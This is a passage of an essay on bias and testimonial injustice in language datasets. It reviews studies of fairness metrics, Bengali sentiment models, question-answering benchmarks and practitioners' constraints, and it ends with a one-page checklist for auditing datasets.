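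The calculation also assumes that the community members were right about the jokes. A builder who trusted the majority would put the community members' true reliability at 77 per cent and find no deficit. The formula can't show who understood the jokes, so the builder has to base the ideal on other evidence, such as how the recipients replied. The people who might have suffered the deficit should help to choose that evidence, and the builder should also publish the score under the rival ideal.

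A builder can also game the score. Suppose members of a community raise 40 objections to a dataset. Independent reviewers find 30 of them justified, and the builder acts on 12 of those. If uptake is the share of objections acted on, the deficit is:

30/40 − 12/40 = 0.45

The builder then invites members to report spelling mistakes, receives 60 valid reports and corrects them all:

90/100 − 72/100 = 0.18

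The score has improved by more than half, but the builder still ignores the same 18 justified objections. Listing those objections would be more informative than either score.

Quaresmini and colleagues also apply measures of economic inequality to goods such as credibility and attention. One is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount. If a dataset builder acted on 5 per cent of each person's objections, the index would be 0, even though the builder had ignored most of everyone's objections. Equality is also a strange target for credibility, because on Fricker's account people should get as much credibility as the evidence supports, and the evidence differs from person to person.

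Quaresmini and colleagues have so far tried the measures only in a simulation, with 100 users in two equal groups and a platform that increased some users' influence on others. Boosting a random half of the users made attention more unequal overall than boosting one group did, but boosting one group separated the groups more. A defender of either policy could therefore pick the index that favoured it. The simulation also measured outcomes by users' opinions, which capture how far users disagree better than whether anyone listened to them. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that finding quantities that track the right thing is a central challenge.

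### Nineteen Bengali datasets

Audits of real datasets measure something narrower. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) studied Bengali sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative. They found 19 datasets through a public search and used each to train two existing language models further, which gave them 38 models to compare. One of the existing models, mBERT, covers 104 languages, and the other, BanglaBERT, was built for Bengali.

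They tested the models on sentences that differed in the gender, religion or nationality they expressed, sometimes through a single word. The common word for water is *pani* among Bangladeshis and *jol* among Indian Bengalis. One model scored "Water is an important element of the environment" at 0.98 out of 1 with *pani* and 0.11 with *jol*.

Of the 38 models, 23 gave higher scores to male identities and 9 to female ones. For religion, 23 favoured Muslim identities and 9 Hindu ones. For nationality, 19 favoured Bangladeshi identities and 10 Indian ones. These counts are a poor guide to the size of the differences, because with thousands of sentence pairs even a small difference can be statistically significant. They also depend on the test. When Das and colleagues compared only whether a sentence was scored as positive or negative, they found a link with gender in 9 models instead of 32.

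The audit then tested whether a model's bias reflected who had made its dataset. The developers of 12 datasets answered a survey about their backgrounds, and there was no significant link for gender, religion or nationality. But the test had little chance of finding one, because most of those who answered were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, which left few other developers for comparison. Developers' identities may still matter, and the models did favour those same identities most often.

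The base model made a difference. Two of the datasets produced a bias towards women with mBERT and towards men with BanglaBERT. Across the three kinds of identity, the BanglaBERT models showed little or no consistent bias in 15 of 57 comparisons, compared with 6 of 57 for mBERT. So neither checking who made a dataset nor testing it with one model is enough to rule out bias. Both base models are old, and larger current ones may behave differently.

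Das and colleagues describe the lower scores as testimonial injustice. That seems hasty, because calling a sentence negative is different from disbelieving it. The description would fit better if, say, a newspaper used the scores to decide which readers' letters an editor should read. The audit also covered only two genders, two religions and two nationalities, because the only available set of test sentences had no others.

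### Who writes the questions

Companies often advertise new models by their scores on question-answering benchmarks, standard sets of questions with reference answers. If the questions mostly concern one part of the world, developers have less reason to make their models accurate about the rest. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviews the papers introducing 30 popular benchmarks and analyses the contents of 20. Kraft coded every paper, and each was also coded by one of twelve outside readers.

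People wrote or labelled material for 29 of the benchmarks, but 17 of those 29 papers gave no demographic information about them. By Kraft's count, no paper reported these people's age, gender or ethnicity, although the outside readers recorded one mention of age. Half of the 30 papers didn't say how the builders chose these people. All but one of the benchmarks were entirely in English, but only 12 papers stated the benchmark's language. About two-thirds of the papers used the word "diverse" or "diversity", always to describe things like topics or vocabulary rather than the people involved.

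The benchmarks' contents leaned towards men and the West. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States made up 56 per cent of the places named. Kraft and colleagues had hoped to test whether such patterns reflected who made the benchmarks, but the papers disclosed too little.

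Some of the other counts are less reliable. The researchers used software to match names in the questions to Wikidata entries, and found many athletes among the men in a set of school maths problems. The problems are mostly about invented people, so the software probably matched their first names to celebrities. The method also can't count anyone without a Wikidata entry, which may hide part of the bias.

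The right proportions aren't obvious, either. A test about American football will mention more men, which is fine if its name makes the subject clear. A benchmark presented as a measure of general knowledge needs a better reason for the imbalance. Even if the questions mentioned equal numbers of men and women, we wouldn't know whether women had any say in deciding what was worth asking.

### What stops practitioners

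Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, surveyed 47 people who worked with language data in the United States, mostly about their own practice. Of the respondents, 96 per cent thought that practitioners' backgrounds can affect a dataset, but only 11 people had experience of reducing bias in training data, and 15 of developing ways to evaluate it. While 28 had considered involving people from varied communities, only 18 described how. One respondent had not done so because "data is usually already collected" by the time the work began.

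Five practitioners discussed the results in a focus group in March 2024. A language engineer said finding bias can be expensive and can damage a company's reputation, which is a reason not to look for it. Short contracts also give workers little incentive to take on difficult problems. The engineer, who had spent about two years as an annotator, said meeting deadlines had mattered more than producing good data.

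Cunningham and colleagues recruited partly through networks concerned with fairness, and chose focus group participants for the quality of their survey answers. We therefore can't infer from the sample how common these views are. Practitioners elsewhere may have even less experience of reducing bias.

Ethical concerns can get lost even among people committed to the same good cause. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The study is mostly not about language datasets, but it is useful because it traces where those concerns get lost.

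Some people didn't recognise a concern. An investigator who linked visa and travel records had almost nothing to say when asked whether this could lead to racial profiling. Others recognised a concern but thought something else mattered more. An intelligence specialist, for example, put detecting exploitation above privacy. One researcher wanted to spend time with the people a tool would affect but had neither the money nor the contacts. A technology developer thought ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. Another team designed a model to protect vulnerable people, but it was rarely used.

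Ethics training might have helped the investigator, but the researcher needed time and money. Another team credited its fieldwork to the "luxury of time" it had at a research institute. A company that wants its dataset builders to act on objections should therefore give someone a budget for that work and the authority to delay a release.

That team had also considered photographing workers so that its screening tool could tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers decided that the photographs would put workers at too much risk. That was probably the right decision, but nobody could learn of it by inspecting the finished tool. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want developers to record the concerns they considered and the alternatives they rejected, information that the standard forms for datasets also lack. The study relies on professionals' accounts of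 their own work and includes no interviews with trafficking survivors.

### An audit on one page

The auditor shouldn't report to the dataset's builder. Documents alone aren't enough, because a completed form can be used as proof of consultation, like the attendance counts in Allegheny County. The auditor should also put the form's questions to a few speakers and labellers without the builder present, and compare their answers with the builder's. A missing document is a weaker sign of trouble in a volunteer project run from a group chat than in a company with a legal department.

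| Question | Evidence to request | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted this dataset, and who could have stopped it? | Notes of the first meetings; any written veto; the log of refused requests | Nobody can name an objection that changed the plan |
| Can speakers find out who has their recordings, and withdraw them? | The consent form in their language; a list of recipients; the result of a trial withdrawal | The builder has never tried to carry out a withdrawal |
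| Who proposed the categories, and which did the builder reject? | Early drafts; "none of these" answers; reasons for each rejection | The final list is the builder's first draft |
| What did each filter remove? | A random sample of removed texts; removal rates by group and topic; readers' verdicts | The builder kept only the texts that survived |
| Could labellers contest an answer safely? | Instructions; pay records; contested answers and the decisions on them | Nobody contested even the answers that were wrong on purpose |
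| Which labels depend on who was in the pool or how the builder combined their answers? | Labels person by person; results under a different mix and a different rule | Only the merged labels still exist |
| Who set the ideal behind each fairness score? | A definition dated before the results; the score under a rival ideal | The definition changed after a bad result |
| Who answers when someone reports a mistake after release? | A named contact; the reports received; corrections in later versions | People get thanks for their reports but no decision |
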